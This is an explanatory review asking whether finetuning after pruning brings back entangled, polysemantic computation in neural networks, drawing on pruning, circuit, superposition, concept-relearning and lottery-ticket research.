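# Does finetuning after pruning for interpretability bring back entangled computation?

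## Pruning, recovery finetuning and what "entangled" means

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network. A network consists of units, which each hold a number while the network runs, and weights, which set how strongly one unit's number affects another's. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero. Neuron pruning removes a whole unit by setting all its weights to zero. Engineers prune mainly to make networks smaller and reduce the compute they need, but some researchers prune because they expect a network with few connections to be easier to understand.

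Pruning usually lowers accuracy, and the standard remedy is recovery finetuning, which trains the model further to restore it. This training changes weights that a researcher may have just interpreted, and its objective does not reward interpretability. It could therefore undo the interpretability gained from pruning by letting functions that looked separate share the same parts of the model again.

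### How pruning chooses what to remove

A mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the grid of weights. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights matched with ones and sets the rest to zero, which gives the pruned network. The methods differ in how they choose which entries of the mask are zero.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. *DSD* (Han, Mao and colleagues, 2016) justifies this with an approximation of the loss, the error score that training reduces. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by an amount that depends on the slope of the loss times *w*, plus half its curvature times *w*². At the end of training the slope is close to zero, so most of the change comes from the curvature term. Calculating curvature takes a lot of compute, so the method ranks weights by size alone. This in effect makes the strong simplification that the loss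 is equally curved in every direction.

Wanda, a rule that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed for language models, also takes account of what flows through a weight. The weight from input *j* to output *i* gets the score

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ measures the overall size of input *j* across a sample of text. Suppose a unit adds up two inputs, with weights 0.5 and 1, and the first input is typically 10 while the second is typically 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.5 and loses a contribution of 5. Wanda deletes the weight of 1 and loses a contribution of 1. Wanda also compares weights only within one output row, that is, among the weights that feed the same unit, so every unit loses the same fraction of its inputs.

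Neither rule depends on which function a weight serves. Wanda may be slightly more likely to keep shared parts, since an input active in two kinds of text will, other things equal, have a larger ‖X_j‖ than an input active in only one.

### Losing accuracy and getting it back

Deleting a weight removes a term from the sum that a unit computes. This changes the unit's value, so later layers receive inputs unlike the ones they were trained on. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, by removing half the weights in its linear layers, which contain nearly all of the model's weights. Average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with the Wanda pruning method and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. Finetuning all the surviving weights then raised the Wanda-pruned model's accuracy to 58.2%.

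Finetuning can also leave a pruned model well short of its original performance. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) studies a harsher form of pruning, the removal of whole layers. It reports that a LLaMA model solved 79.3% of a set of school mathematics problems before pruning, 0.9% after pruning, and at best 51.5% after finetuning on the same kind of problem.

Recovery finetuning can train the pruned model on labels, meaning the correct answers in a dataset, or use distillation, which trains it to match the outputs of the unpruned or "dense" model. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) examines both methods for models that handle images and text, and Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, does the same for image classifiers. Distillation on outputs keeps the pruned model's answers close to the dense model's, but the pruned model can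 still compute them differently. Training on labels doesn't require even the answers to match the dense model's.

The teacher can also be a different model from the pruned one. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) trained pruned reasoning models of several sizes on worked solutions from a dense model with 14 billion weights. The smaller models could learn skills they lacked before pruning, so a rise in accuracy was only partly recovery.

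### Keeping the mask or letting it go

Fixed-mask finetuning keeps the pruned weights at zero by multiplying the weights by the mask again after every update. Sun and colleagues kept the mask fixed, as did Zhang.

In released-mask finetuning, the pruned weights can become nonzero again. In the classic example, Han and colleagues train a dense network, prune it, retrain it under the mask, and then remove the mask. They then train the whole network at a tenth of the original learning rate, with the pruned weights starting from zero. By the end, the formerly pruned weights had spread out around zero, while the distribution of the surviving weights had hardly changed. They wanted to improve accuracy and weren't trying to keep the network sparse.

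Finetuning can also undo pruning by accident. LoRA, a common method for finetuning language models, leaves the weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. That product generally has no zeros, so adding it to a pruned matrix makes the pruned weights nonzero again. *LoRS* (2025) warns of this, and *PERP* (2023) sorts variants of LoRA by whether they can merge into the weights without destroying the sparsity. *To Reason but Not to Stop* keeps the pruned weights at zero by multiplying the product by the pruning mask before adding it, and checks the zeros afterwards.

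LoRA finetuning can reconnect units that the pruning mask had disconnected, even if the LoRA matrices are stored separately. Sun and colleagues stored them separately in their lower-compute finetuning runs, and half the weights in the main matrix stayed at zero. But the layer adds the output of the LoRA matrices to that of the main matrix, so a signal can still pass between the disconnected units, and counting zeros in the main matrix would not reveal this.

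The answer may well depend on whether finetuning keeps the pruning mask fixed. If the mask is released, deleted connections can grow back, and mixing can return along its old path. A fixed mask prevents this, but mixing can still return through the remaining connections. A unit that kept inputs from two sources can take on a second function when those weights change in size, and a signal can travel indirectly through an intermediate unit. A fixed mask guarantees only that if no path remains between two parts of the network, finetuning cannot create one.

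### Nodes, edges, circuits and ablation

The parts that two functions can share are nodes and edges. A node is a single unit of the network, such as a neuron or a channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. A circuit is a small set of nodes and edges that is enough to reproduce one behaviour of the model. The smallest example in Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, has three nodes joined by two edges. The nodes are one neuron, the channel it reads from and the channel it writes to.

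A fuller example from the same work is a small model of Python code that has to end a string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. Near the input, one neuron is active for any opening quote mark, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head (a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string, where the model writes the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

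Researchers test such an explanation by ablating nodes, which means replacing their activations with something uninformative, and checking whether the behaviour survives. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside it is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit's nodes are ablated.

Replacing an ablated node's value with zero is simple, but zero is abnormal for a node whose value is normally near 5, and the damage may come from that abnormality. Gao and colleagues use the node's mean instead. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses the node's value on a slightly altered input. In the quote example, that input could be the same line of code with the other kind of quote mark, so that the ablated part has a plausible value but carries the wrong information.

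Bhaskar and colleagues call a circuit faithful when its outputs stay close to the full model's. A stricter definition also requires the circuit to work the same way the full model does.

Their method is also called pruning, but it freezes the weights and learns only which edges one task needs. The model doesn't change, so there is no lost performance to recover. The pruning that precedes recovery finetuning does change the model that people go on to use.

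### How a sparse network can still be entangled

Computation is entangled when the same parts serve several functions, so that nobody can change or read one function without the others. A very small network shows that sparsity does not rule out entanglement.

Suppose a small network has two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. One input signals an open quote and the other an open bracket. One output predicts a closing quote and the other a closing bracket. The network has twelve weights when fully connected. Two possible prunings each keep four of them.

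In the first wiring, the quote input feeds hidden unit 1, which feeds the quote output, and the bracket input feeds hidden unit 2, which feeds the bracket output. Ablating unit 1 disables the quote output without affecting the bracket output.

In the second wiring, both inputs feed hidden unit 1, the quote with weight +1 and the bracket with weight −1. Unit 1 feeds the quote output with weight +1 and the bracket output with weight −1, and negative output values are set to zero. A quote alone sets unit 1 to 1 and triggers the quote output, while a bracket alone sets it to −1 and triggers the bracket output. Eight of the twelve weights are zero, as before, but ablating unit 1 now disables both functions.

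Unit 1 in the second wiring is a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated concepts. It is also an example of superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions by letting the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same arrangement. A network might learn it because it saves a unit and rarely fails if the inputs are seldom on. It fails only when both inputs are on at once, because they cancel. If each is on independently one time in twenty, that happens one time in four hundred.

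Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored on two neurons, one each. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features are still at right angles and rotating them back separates them perfectly. Finetuning could therefore raise the number of polysemantic neurons without making any features overlap. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to read neuron by neuron whether or not features overlap, but someone who can find the right directions is hindered only by overlap.

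"Modular" likewise has two meanings, one about wiring and one about use. Structural modularity is how cleanly the graph of weights splits into groups with few connections between them. Zhang measures it by splitting the graph into groups and adding up the share of each group's connections that leave the group. Because any sparse graph is easier to split, Zhang compares the result with shuffled copies of the same weights. Functional modularity is how far different functions use different parts of the network. One of Zhang's measures of it is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's circuits.

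The first wiring above has perfect structural modularity because it consists of two disconnected pieces. Its functional modularity depends on which functions we consider. Closing a quote and closing a bracket use separate pieces, but finishing a quoted word inside a list and finishing one inside a function call each require both. Separate groups of weights are therefore not proof of separate functions. In the image classifiers that Zhang pruned, the weights became more modular but the circuits did not.

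### Three ways for mixing to be there after finetuning

When two functions share nodes in a pruned and finetuned network, this mixing may be inherited (pruning never removed it), rebuilt (pruning removed it and finetuning restored it) or new (the dense model did not have it). Finding mixing in the finetuned network alone therefore does not show that finetuning brought it back. Telling the three cases apart requires the same measurement before pruning, after pruning and after finetuning.

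| | Dense model | After pruning, before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited mixing | shared | shared | shared |
| Rebuilt mixing | shared | separate | shared |
| New mixing | separate | separate | shared |
| Lasting separation | shared | separate | separate |

The middle column is hard to fill in because pruning can leave a model with hardly any function to find a circuit for. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned half the neurons of a small language model that had learned to pick out names in text, and its score fell from 0.94 to 0.03, where 1 is perfect. If two functions share nothing because neither works, pruning has broken them, not separated them. The comparison is only informative at a sparsity where the pruned model still does both tasks.

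Testing for new mixing also requires a finetuned dense control. This is an unpruned model given the same finetuning. If the sharing appears in the control too, finetuning produced it without pruning.

Whether finetuning brings back entanglement also depends on whether we track individual neurons or pairs of concepts. After pruning the neurons for place-related words and retraining, Lo and colleagues found a neuron that responded to those words as well as some of the words it had responded to before. The mixture is new to that neuron. But if the pruned neurons had also combined places with those other concepts, retraining has rebuilt an old mixture in a different location.

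### What is at stake for a reader of the network

The main argument for pruning as an aid to interpretation is that it saves labour. In a dense network each neuron connects to thousands of others, and tracing one behaviour means ruling out nearly all of them. The components of the quote circuit had 41 edges to the rest of the model, few enough to check by hand. Gao and colleagues achieved this sparsity by training with most weights at zero, which they describe as extremely inefficient. Pruning a finished model takes far less compute, so it would be preferable if it gave the same benefit.

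An auditor, meaning anyone who has to vouch for what a model does, would use a pruned model to make statements such as "this node handles quotes and nothing else". Finetuning after pruning may give the node a second function, or allow other nodes to handle quotes too. Switching the node off would then damage something unrelated, or fail to stop the model from handling quotes. The auditor would not see a drop in accuracy, the usual warning sign, because finetuning has just raised it.

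In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) pruned models while keeping their sparse autoencoders fixed. Sparse autoencoders are tools that re-describe a model's activations as combinations of nameable features. They point out that 5% of these features can behave wrongly even when the overall quality score is 0.99. They did not retrain the models after pruning, so their results are relevant to outdated analyses in general but don't show the effect of recovery finetuning.

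There are three possible views of that effect. The first is that recovery finetuning rebuilds mixed computation, because the network has to restore its lost functions with fewer parts, so the remaining parts each perform several. The second is that the remaining weights stay close to the dense model's solution and finetuning leads back to it, with the same functions sharing the same units as before. The third is that pruning removed connections without ever separating the functions, so the computation was still entangled when finetuning began. All three views are inferred from research that was mostly about other questions, such as how far a network can shrink or which sparse networks train well.

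## The view that recovery finetuning rebuilds mixed computation

The loss in recovery finetuning measures wrong answers, so it is the same whether two functions use one neuron or two. On the first view, this leads functions to share neurons once pruning has removed some of the parts, because the loss falls whenever a surviving neuron takes on a lost function. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so it will make that change even if the neuron already does something else.

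### Two features and one surviving unit

Suppose a network has to copy two features, *a* and *b*, from its input to its output. Each feature is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network has two hidden units, h1 = *a* and h2 = *b*. Each unit feeds a separate output through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network makes no errors, and each unit has one function.

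Removing h2 makes the output for *b* always zero. This is wrong by 1 whenever *b* is on, so the expected squared error is 0.1.

Whether finetuning can repair this depends on the remaining weights. Trained networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, so suppose the intact network also had two slightly negative weights, *u* from *b* to h1 and *v* from h1 to the output for *b*, both too small to matter. With h2 gone, they form the only path from *b* to its output. When only *b* is on, h1 equals *u* and the output for *b* equals *u* × *v*. If both weights are −0.1, the output is 0.01, but it should be 1. Making either weight more negative raises the output, so gradient descent pushes both down, and as each grows in magnitude, the push on the other gets stronger.

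Training can reach *u* = *v* = −1 in this way. Then h1 = *a* − *b*, and the two outputs are ReLU(h1) and ReLU(−h1).

| Features on | Probability | h1 | Output for *a* | Output for *b* | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* only | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* only | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The expected error is now 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, a fifth of what it was. The pruned weights stayed at zero throughout, so a fixed mask would have allowed every step. But h1 now carries both features, like the shared unit in the quote and bracket example. Further training can lower the error a little more without separating them. For example, the error is 0.0125 with *u* = −0.5 and *v* = −2, because half of *a* gets through when both features are on.

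This is new mixing, since the dense network kept the two features apart. But the argument depends only on the loss and the number of units, so it also applies to features that the dense network had mixed somewhere else, and mixing those again would count as rebuilding.

The result also depends on the pruning method. Removing a whole neuron, as here, leaves the small weights *u* and *v* in place. Magnitude pruning would delete those two first and keep the large weights that carry *a* and *b* separately. If it also cut the main path for *b*, no route from *b* to its output would remain, so fixed-mask finetuning could not restore *b*. Even releasing the mask might not help in a network this small, because when *u* and *v* are both exactly zero, neither receives any gradient. The signs of *u* and *v* also matter, because if *u* is positive and *v* negative, the output for *b* stays at zero and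 training shrinks *u*. A large network has many more possible routes, so at least one is more likely to be usable.

### When a shortage of parts favours sharing

If each feature is on with probability *p*, losing one of them gives an expected error of *p*, and sharing a unit gives 2*p*². Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half, and its proportional advantage is largest for rare features. At *p* = 0.01, the error from sharing is one fiftieth of the error from losing a feature.

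The general version of this is the capacity argument, which holds that a network with more features than units performs best when its most valuable features have their own units and the others overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes a similar result to Scherlis and colleagues, who in 2022 modeled how a network's capacity is divided among its features and found that the less important ones tend to overlap. Pruning leaves fewer units for the same number of features the task requires, so more features should overlap, and heavier pruning should produce more mixing.

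Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested how compression affects a language model. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. Then they trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to reproduce the output of one of the sparse layers. To trace the old functions, they recorded which new neurons were active when each old neuron was. A typical new neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 old ones. One new neuron combined four unrelated old neurons, including one for body parts after the word "own" and one for expressions of time after "upon".

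This is good evidence that a small layer trained to do the work of a large one ends up with mixed neurons. It is weaker evidence about pruning, because the new layer started from scratch and had no surviving neurons with functions of their own. The experiment also changed both the number of neurons and the limit on how many could be active, and the limit may matter more. Korznikov and colleagues scored neurons by how well a short description predicts when they are active, with 0.5 for guessing. Neurons scored 0.866 in the sparse model and 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width, so removing the limit was enough to make neurons hard to read, even with the same number of neurons. The figure of 150 may also be too high, because eight old neurons are active at any moment and a new neuron that reproduces one of them gets some credit for the other seven.

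The capacity argument also assumes that the pruned model has too little room for what it has to compute, which may not be true. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed neurons from Qwen language models and then finetuned them. In a 1.5-billion-weight version trained for code, the models that had lost 10% and 15% of their neurons did better after finetuning than the one that had lost 5%. If the remaining neurons had already been overloaded at 5%, further pruning should have made performance worse. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) also reports that extra training lets small networks trained on parity problems keep working at higher sparsity. The Qwen study measured accuracy and a form of instability it calls "traps", but not what individual neurons responded to.

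Shi and colleagues note that mixed neurons can appear even in models with spare capacity. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes one way this can happen. The random starting weights happen to align several features with one neuron early in training, and gradient descent then strengthens the overlap even though the model doesn't need it. Finetuning might therefore mix functions even in a lightly pruned model. In that case, mixing would not have to increase with the amount of pruning, although the capacity argument predicts that it does.

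### The experiment on relearned concepts

In January 2024, Lo and colleagues reported an experiment that looked for this kind of reuse in language models. It appeared that August in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They first finetuned DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2 to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text.

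To find the neurons that represented place names, Lo and colleagues compared average activations. Let q(z) be the list of every neuron's average activation on words with label z. The ranking score for place names is

r(z) = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where z is the label for places and the sum runs over all the other labels z′. A neuron ranks high if its average activation on place names is far from its average on other kinds of word. They pruned the top half of the neurons in this ranking. Then they retrained the model on the naming task for eight epochs, or passes through the training data, and ranked the neurons again.

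Performance came back quickly. The table gives F1, a score that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. The last row is a comparison in which half the neurons were removed at random.

| Model and neurons removed | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
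| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The concept also seemed to have moved. In DistilBERT, the last layer (layer 6) held 22.1% of the highly ranked neurons before pruning and 9.0% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. Lo and colleagues concluded that place names had moved to earlier layers, and that the neurons that now represented them tended to be ones that had previously responded to similar words.

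Lo and colleagues' main example of mixing is a neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT that came to respond to places as well as some of its old words. Before pruning, the five words that activated it most were "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The researchers take this as a sign that retraining makes neurons polysemantic.

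### How well the experiment supports the view

The example neuron was already mixed before pruning. A year, a metal and a breed of horse have little in common, and "Egyptian" is close to a place name. Retraining changed which concepts the neuron combined, but it did not turn a clean neuron into a mixed one. In a clearer example, after Lo and colleagues removed the neurons for people's names, another neuron's top five words changed from "exist", "investment", "halt", "substitution" and "dog" to "exist", "Las", "Hoover", "Spencer" and "es".

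Most neurons in the late layers may have lost their old concepts completely. Lo and colleagues compared a neuron's old and new concepts by converting its top words before and after into word vectors and measuring the similarity of the averages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the experiment on people's names, the average similarity was 0.93 in the embedding layer, where the network first turns words into numbers, but only 0.04 in the last layer. This suggests that new concepts replaced the old ones more than they blended with them. The last layer was also where the surviving neurons ranked highest for people's names.

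The shift between layers is also smaller than it appears. Lo and colleagues removed half of the neurons, and 22.1% of those removed were in layer 6. DistilBERT has seven equally wide layers if we count the embedding layer, so layer 6 lost about three quarters of its neurons, and the rest made up about 6.5% of the survivors. After retraining, they accounted for 9.0% of the highly ranked neurons, more than their share of the survivors. Layer 4 had about 15% of the survivors, by the same calculation, and 20.1% of the highly ranked neurons. Both layers were over-represented to a similar degree, and layer 6's share fell mainly because it had fewer neurons left.

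The results for the other two models are inconclusive. In GPT-2, the last layer's share of highly ranked neurons rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, so the concept seemed to move to later layers. For DistilGPT2, the last layer's share in the unpruned model is 26% in the concept pruning results but 7% in the random pruning results. Both figures should describe the same kind of model, so a shift measured from either is hard to trust.

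These measurements only correlate a neuron's activity with the words it is active on, and a neuron can be active on place names without the model using it to label them. A direct test would ablate one of the supposedly mixed neurons after retraining and check whether the model gets worse both at place names and at whatever the neuron did before. Lo and colleagues did not run that test. They also caution that the link between a neuron's old concept and the one it relearns is uncertain, because the scores vary widely.

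The ranking may not have found the neurons that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, removing half the neurons at random did far more damage than removing the half ranked highest for place names. One possible reason is that almost none of the highly ranked neurons were in the embedding layer, so concept pruning left that layer nearly intact, while random pruning would have removed about half of it. Lo and colleagues report no random comparison for DistilBERT, so the fall to 0.034 could come from losing half of the network rather than from losing place names specifically.

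Rankings of this kind can fail in two ways, as *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) found in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off the 14 neurons identified for "dog" left the model able to draw dogs, so the concept was partly elsewhere in the model. Switching off the 23 identified for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also spoiled unrelated images, such as realistic pictures of men, which means those neurons were already used for other concepts before any recovery training.

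Lo and colleagues also didn't finetune an unpruned model for comparison, which makes it hard to attribute the changes to pruning. DistilGPT2 ended with a higher score than it had before pruning, so it must have learned something new during retraining as well as recovering what it had lost. In Zhang's image classifiers, finetuning alone changed most neuron measures at least as much as pruning to 70% sparsity did. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports a related effect in GPT-2 small. When the model was finetuned on a single task without pruning, additional attention heads began performing functions that other heads already performed. Some of the change in Lo and colleagues' neurons might therefore have occurred in an unpruned model too.

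It is unclear whether the pruned neurons stayed at zero. Lo and colleagues describe multiplying the weights by a mask once, before retraining, and do not say whether they applied it again after each update. Their diagrams of the retrained models show the pruned neurons as inactive, which suggests that they did not recover. But the abstract mentions tracking concepts "in pruned neurons during retraining", and the pseudocode compares retrained neurons with their earlier state in the pruned set. If the pruned neurons could recover, the experiment was released-mask finetuning and provides weaker evidence about whether the surviving neurons took on extra work.

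The experiment removed the neurons that ranked highest for a function, whereas ordinary pruning tries to keep the weights that contribute most. The remaining neurons were therefore under more pressure to take on extra functions than an auditor would usually encounter. Even so, the evidence for newly mixed neurons consists of a few examples judged by their top five words.

### Leftovers or a new home

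Fast recovery is sometimes a sign that pruning did not fully remove a function. If so, the remaining components did not have to learn it from scratch, and at least some of the mixing was there before finetuning. Lo and colleagues describe recovery in two epochs as quick, but their unpruned models had needed only three epochs to learn the naming task. Judging whether two epochs is fast would require a comparison with a similarly damaged model that had never learned the task.

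*Lost but not erased* (2026) made a similar comparison with speech models, though without pruning. It trained models on German for 8,400 updates, then on French, and later on German again. They relearned German faster than models never exposed to it, but lost this advantage when the earliest layers were cut out, so the trace that sped up relearning was in those layers.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, designing it so that removing the parts that learned biology would leave few traces of that knowledge. During training, text labelled as biology could change only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block. They then set those parts to zero and finetuned the whole model on a mixture of text that included biology. The model needed 350 steps to regain the performance of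 an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed with a standard unlearning method needed only 50.

The function came back in every case, so removing its parts did not prevent relearning, but it came back slowly when the remaining parts of the network gave it little to build on. Shilov and colleagues measured loss rather than location, so their result does not show whether the relearned biology ended up in neurons that were already doing something else. The capacity argument would apply most directly if it did.

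Some evidence suggests that neurons that already perform one function do not easily take on another. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks that detect logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being on. Researchers can read directly from the weights which clauses each neuron detects. In one condition, they trained a new network on every clause except one and then finetuned it on all of them. No run reached 80% detection of the missing clause within 60 epochs. Training on that clause alone succeeded, taking a median of 17 epochs. Both cases used the same number of neurons, so a lack of neurons does not explain the failure. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the arrangement learned for the other clauses had little room for a new one.

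When they instead erased a clause by making small changes to the weights of a trained network, finetuning often restored it even without examples of it. With one erasure method, finetuning only on the other clauses restored detection in 83% of runs, and it moved the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction to the erasure. Chhabra and colleagues, who cite the 2024 experiment as their inspiration, found something similar in GPT-2 small. They trained it on sentences that ended with the wrong name until it could no longer supply the right one, then retrained it on correct sentences. Within a few epochs, the attention heads that had originally performed the task were performing it again. Neither experiment removed any neurons, so the network could still return to its original computation. Pruning removes some of the components that carried out that computation, and how much of them survives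 determines whether finetuning can restore it or has to produce a different one.

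## The view that recovery finetuning returns to the original solution

On the second view, finetuning restores the dense model's solution, because pruning leaves most of the computation in place and training only has to repair it. Each part of the model therefore ends up as clean or as mixed as it was before pruning.

Most of the evidence comes from work on "lottery tickets", which began in 2018 and had little to do with interpretability. Researchers wanted to know whether they could train a small network from the start instead of training a large one and pruning it. To find out, they repeatedly pruned and retrained image classifiers, and some then checked how similar the retrained networks were to the earlier ones.

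### The lottery ticket procedure

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match its test accuracy when trained alone, in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting weights happen to suit it. Their procedure for finding one had five steps:

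1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train again with the mask fixed, then go back to step 3.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so eight rounds leave 0.8⁸ = 16.8% of the original weights and ten leave 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7%.

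On a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, the procedure removed more than 96% of the weights before accuracy fell below the original level. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but gave the surviving weights new random starting values. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as these controls and was half a percentage point more accurate. The ticket's performance therefore depended on its original starting weights as well as the mask.

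Resetting the weights to their initial values failed on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found that tickets from ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the dense network. The tickets matched the dense network when the researchers reset the weights to values from a little later in training, a method now called rewinding.

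### Rewinding and ordinary finetuning

Rewinding can also recover accuracy after pruning. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) compares it with finetuning and with a hybrid that rewinds only the learning rate, the number that scales each training step. In the table, *t* is the number of epochs of retraining.

| Method | Weights at the start of retraining | Learning rate |
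|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | final values | the last and lowest rate, held constant |
| Weight rewinding | values from *t* epochs before the end | the original rates for the last *t* epochs |
| Learning-rate rewinding | final values | the original rates for the last *t* epochs |

The difference in learning rate can be large. One of their networks trained for 182 epochs, at a rate of 0.1 for the first half and 0.001 for roughly the last quarter. Finetuning used 0.001 throughout, so for the same gradient its steps were a hundredth the size of those taken by a network rewound into the first half. Finetuning therefore tends to move the weights less than rewinding does.

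Both kinds of rewinding gave higher accuracy than finetuning, especially after heavy pruning. *Reproducibility Study* (2021) confirmed that rewinding can mostly replace finetuning, but found that learning-rate rewinding lost a lot of accuracy on one larger network.

Most lottery ticket experiments used weight rewinding, so they are indirect evidence about finetuning. A rewound network starts from a point on the path that led the dense network to its solution, while a finetuned network starts from the end of that path with some of its weights missing. A low learning rate keeps the finetuned network close to this damaged state, but doesn't necessarily return it to the original solution. So even if rewound networks return to their old solution, finetuned networks may not, although finetuning moves them less.

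### How to tell whether two networks share a solution

Frankle and colleagues tested whether two trained networks had reached the same solution by blending their weights. If the blends work as well as the two originals, the networks are "linearly mode connected", meaning that a straight line of low error joins them. The error barrier measures how far this fails. Write E(w) for the error of a network with weights w. In the version that Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use, the barrier between w₁ and w₂ is

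B(w₁, w₂) = max over α between 0 and 1 of [ E(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αE(w₁) − (1 − α)E(w₂) ]

Suppose two networks each have an error of 24%. The barrier is zero if every blend of them also has an error of 24%, and 36 percentage points if the worst blend has an error of 60%. Frankle and colleagues instead subtracted the plain average of the two errors, which gives the same result here, and counted anything below 2 points as no barrier. *Model Merging* (2026) still uses this measure to explain when people can average the weights of several models without losing performance.

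A low barrier seems to be evidence about layout, because blending fails when two networks keep the same functions in different neurons. The small network from the previous section copies features *a* and *b* through one hidden unit each, and a copy with the two units swapped also works perfectly. But in a half-and-half blend of the two networks, each unit carries half of *a* and half of *b*, and when only *a* is on, both outputs are 0.5.

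Frankle and colleagues used the barrier to find out when training settles on a solution. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order. When they copied a ResNet at the start of training, some blends of the two finished networks did no better than guessing. When they copied ResNet-50 after 20% of its training, or the smaller ResNet-20 after 3%, there was no barrier. Pruned networks matched the dense network's accuracy only if their copies also had no barrier between them. This suggests that rewinding to an early point works because training is already confined to one region of solutions by then.

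### Where retrained networks ended up

Paul and colleagues asked whether a network returns to the same region after each round of pruning. They compared the trained networks from consecutive rounds in three sizes of ResNet. At higher sparsities, they found no barrier between the two networks as long as both matched the dense network's accuracy. A barrier appeared when a further round of pruning lowered accuracy.

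Paul and colleagues also examined the network after pruning but before retraining. In the early rounds, pruning left it in the low-error region around the previous solution. In later rounds, pruning pushed it out and retraining brought it back. At the highest sparsities, retraining no longer brought it back. This view of recovery predicts the middle case. Paul and colleagues explain that case by showing that training from the rewound weights led to the same region even after random changes to those weights as large as the changes from pruning.

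But each network returned to the solution of the previous round, and small changes can add up over many rounds. For ResNet-50, a barrier separated the earliest matching network from the last one, although none separated networks from neighbouring rounds. The dense network and the sparsest matching network may therefore not share a solution.

Plain finetuning also did worse than rewinding in this kind of repeated pruning. Retraining after rewinding produced new weights close to zero, which the next round could remove with little harm. Finetuning produced fewer of them, so the next round had to remove larger weights, which moved the network further from its previous solution.

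Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*. They pruned 80% of the weights in a ResNet-50, applied its mask to weights from early in training and trained the resulting tickets. They also trained networks with the same mask but random starting weights. The tickets ended at a distance of 39 from the original pruned network in weight space, compared with 216 for the networks with random starting weights. A barrier separated the pruned network from the networks with random starting weights, but not from the tickets.

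The tickets also disagreed with the original sparse network on only 9.4% of test images, compared with 20.3% for the networks with random starting weights and 16.2% for networks pruned separately. Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they came from, and that this limits their ability to find new ones.

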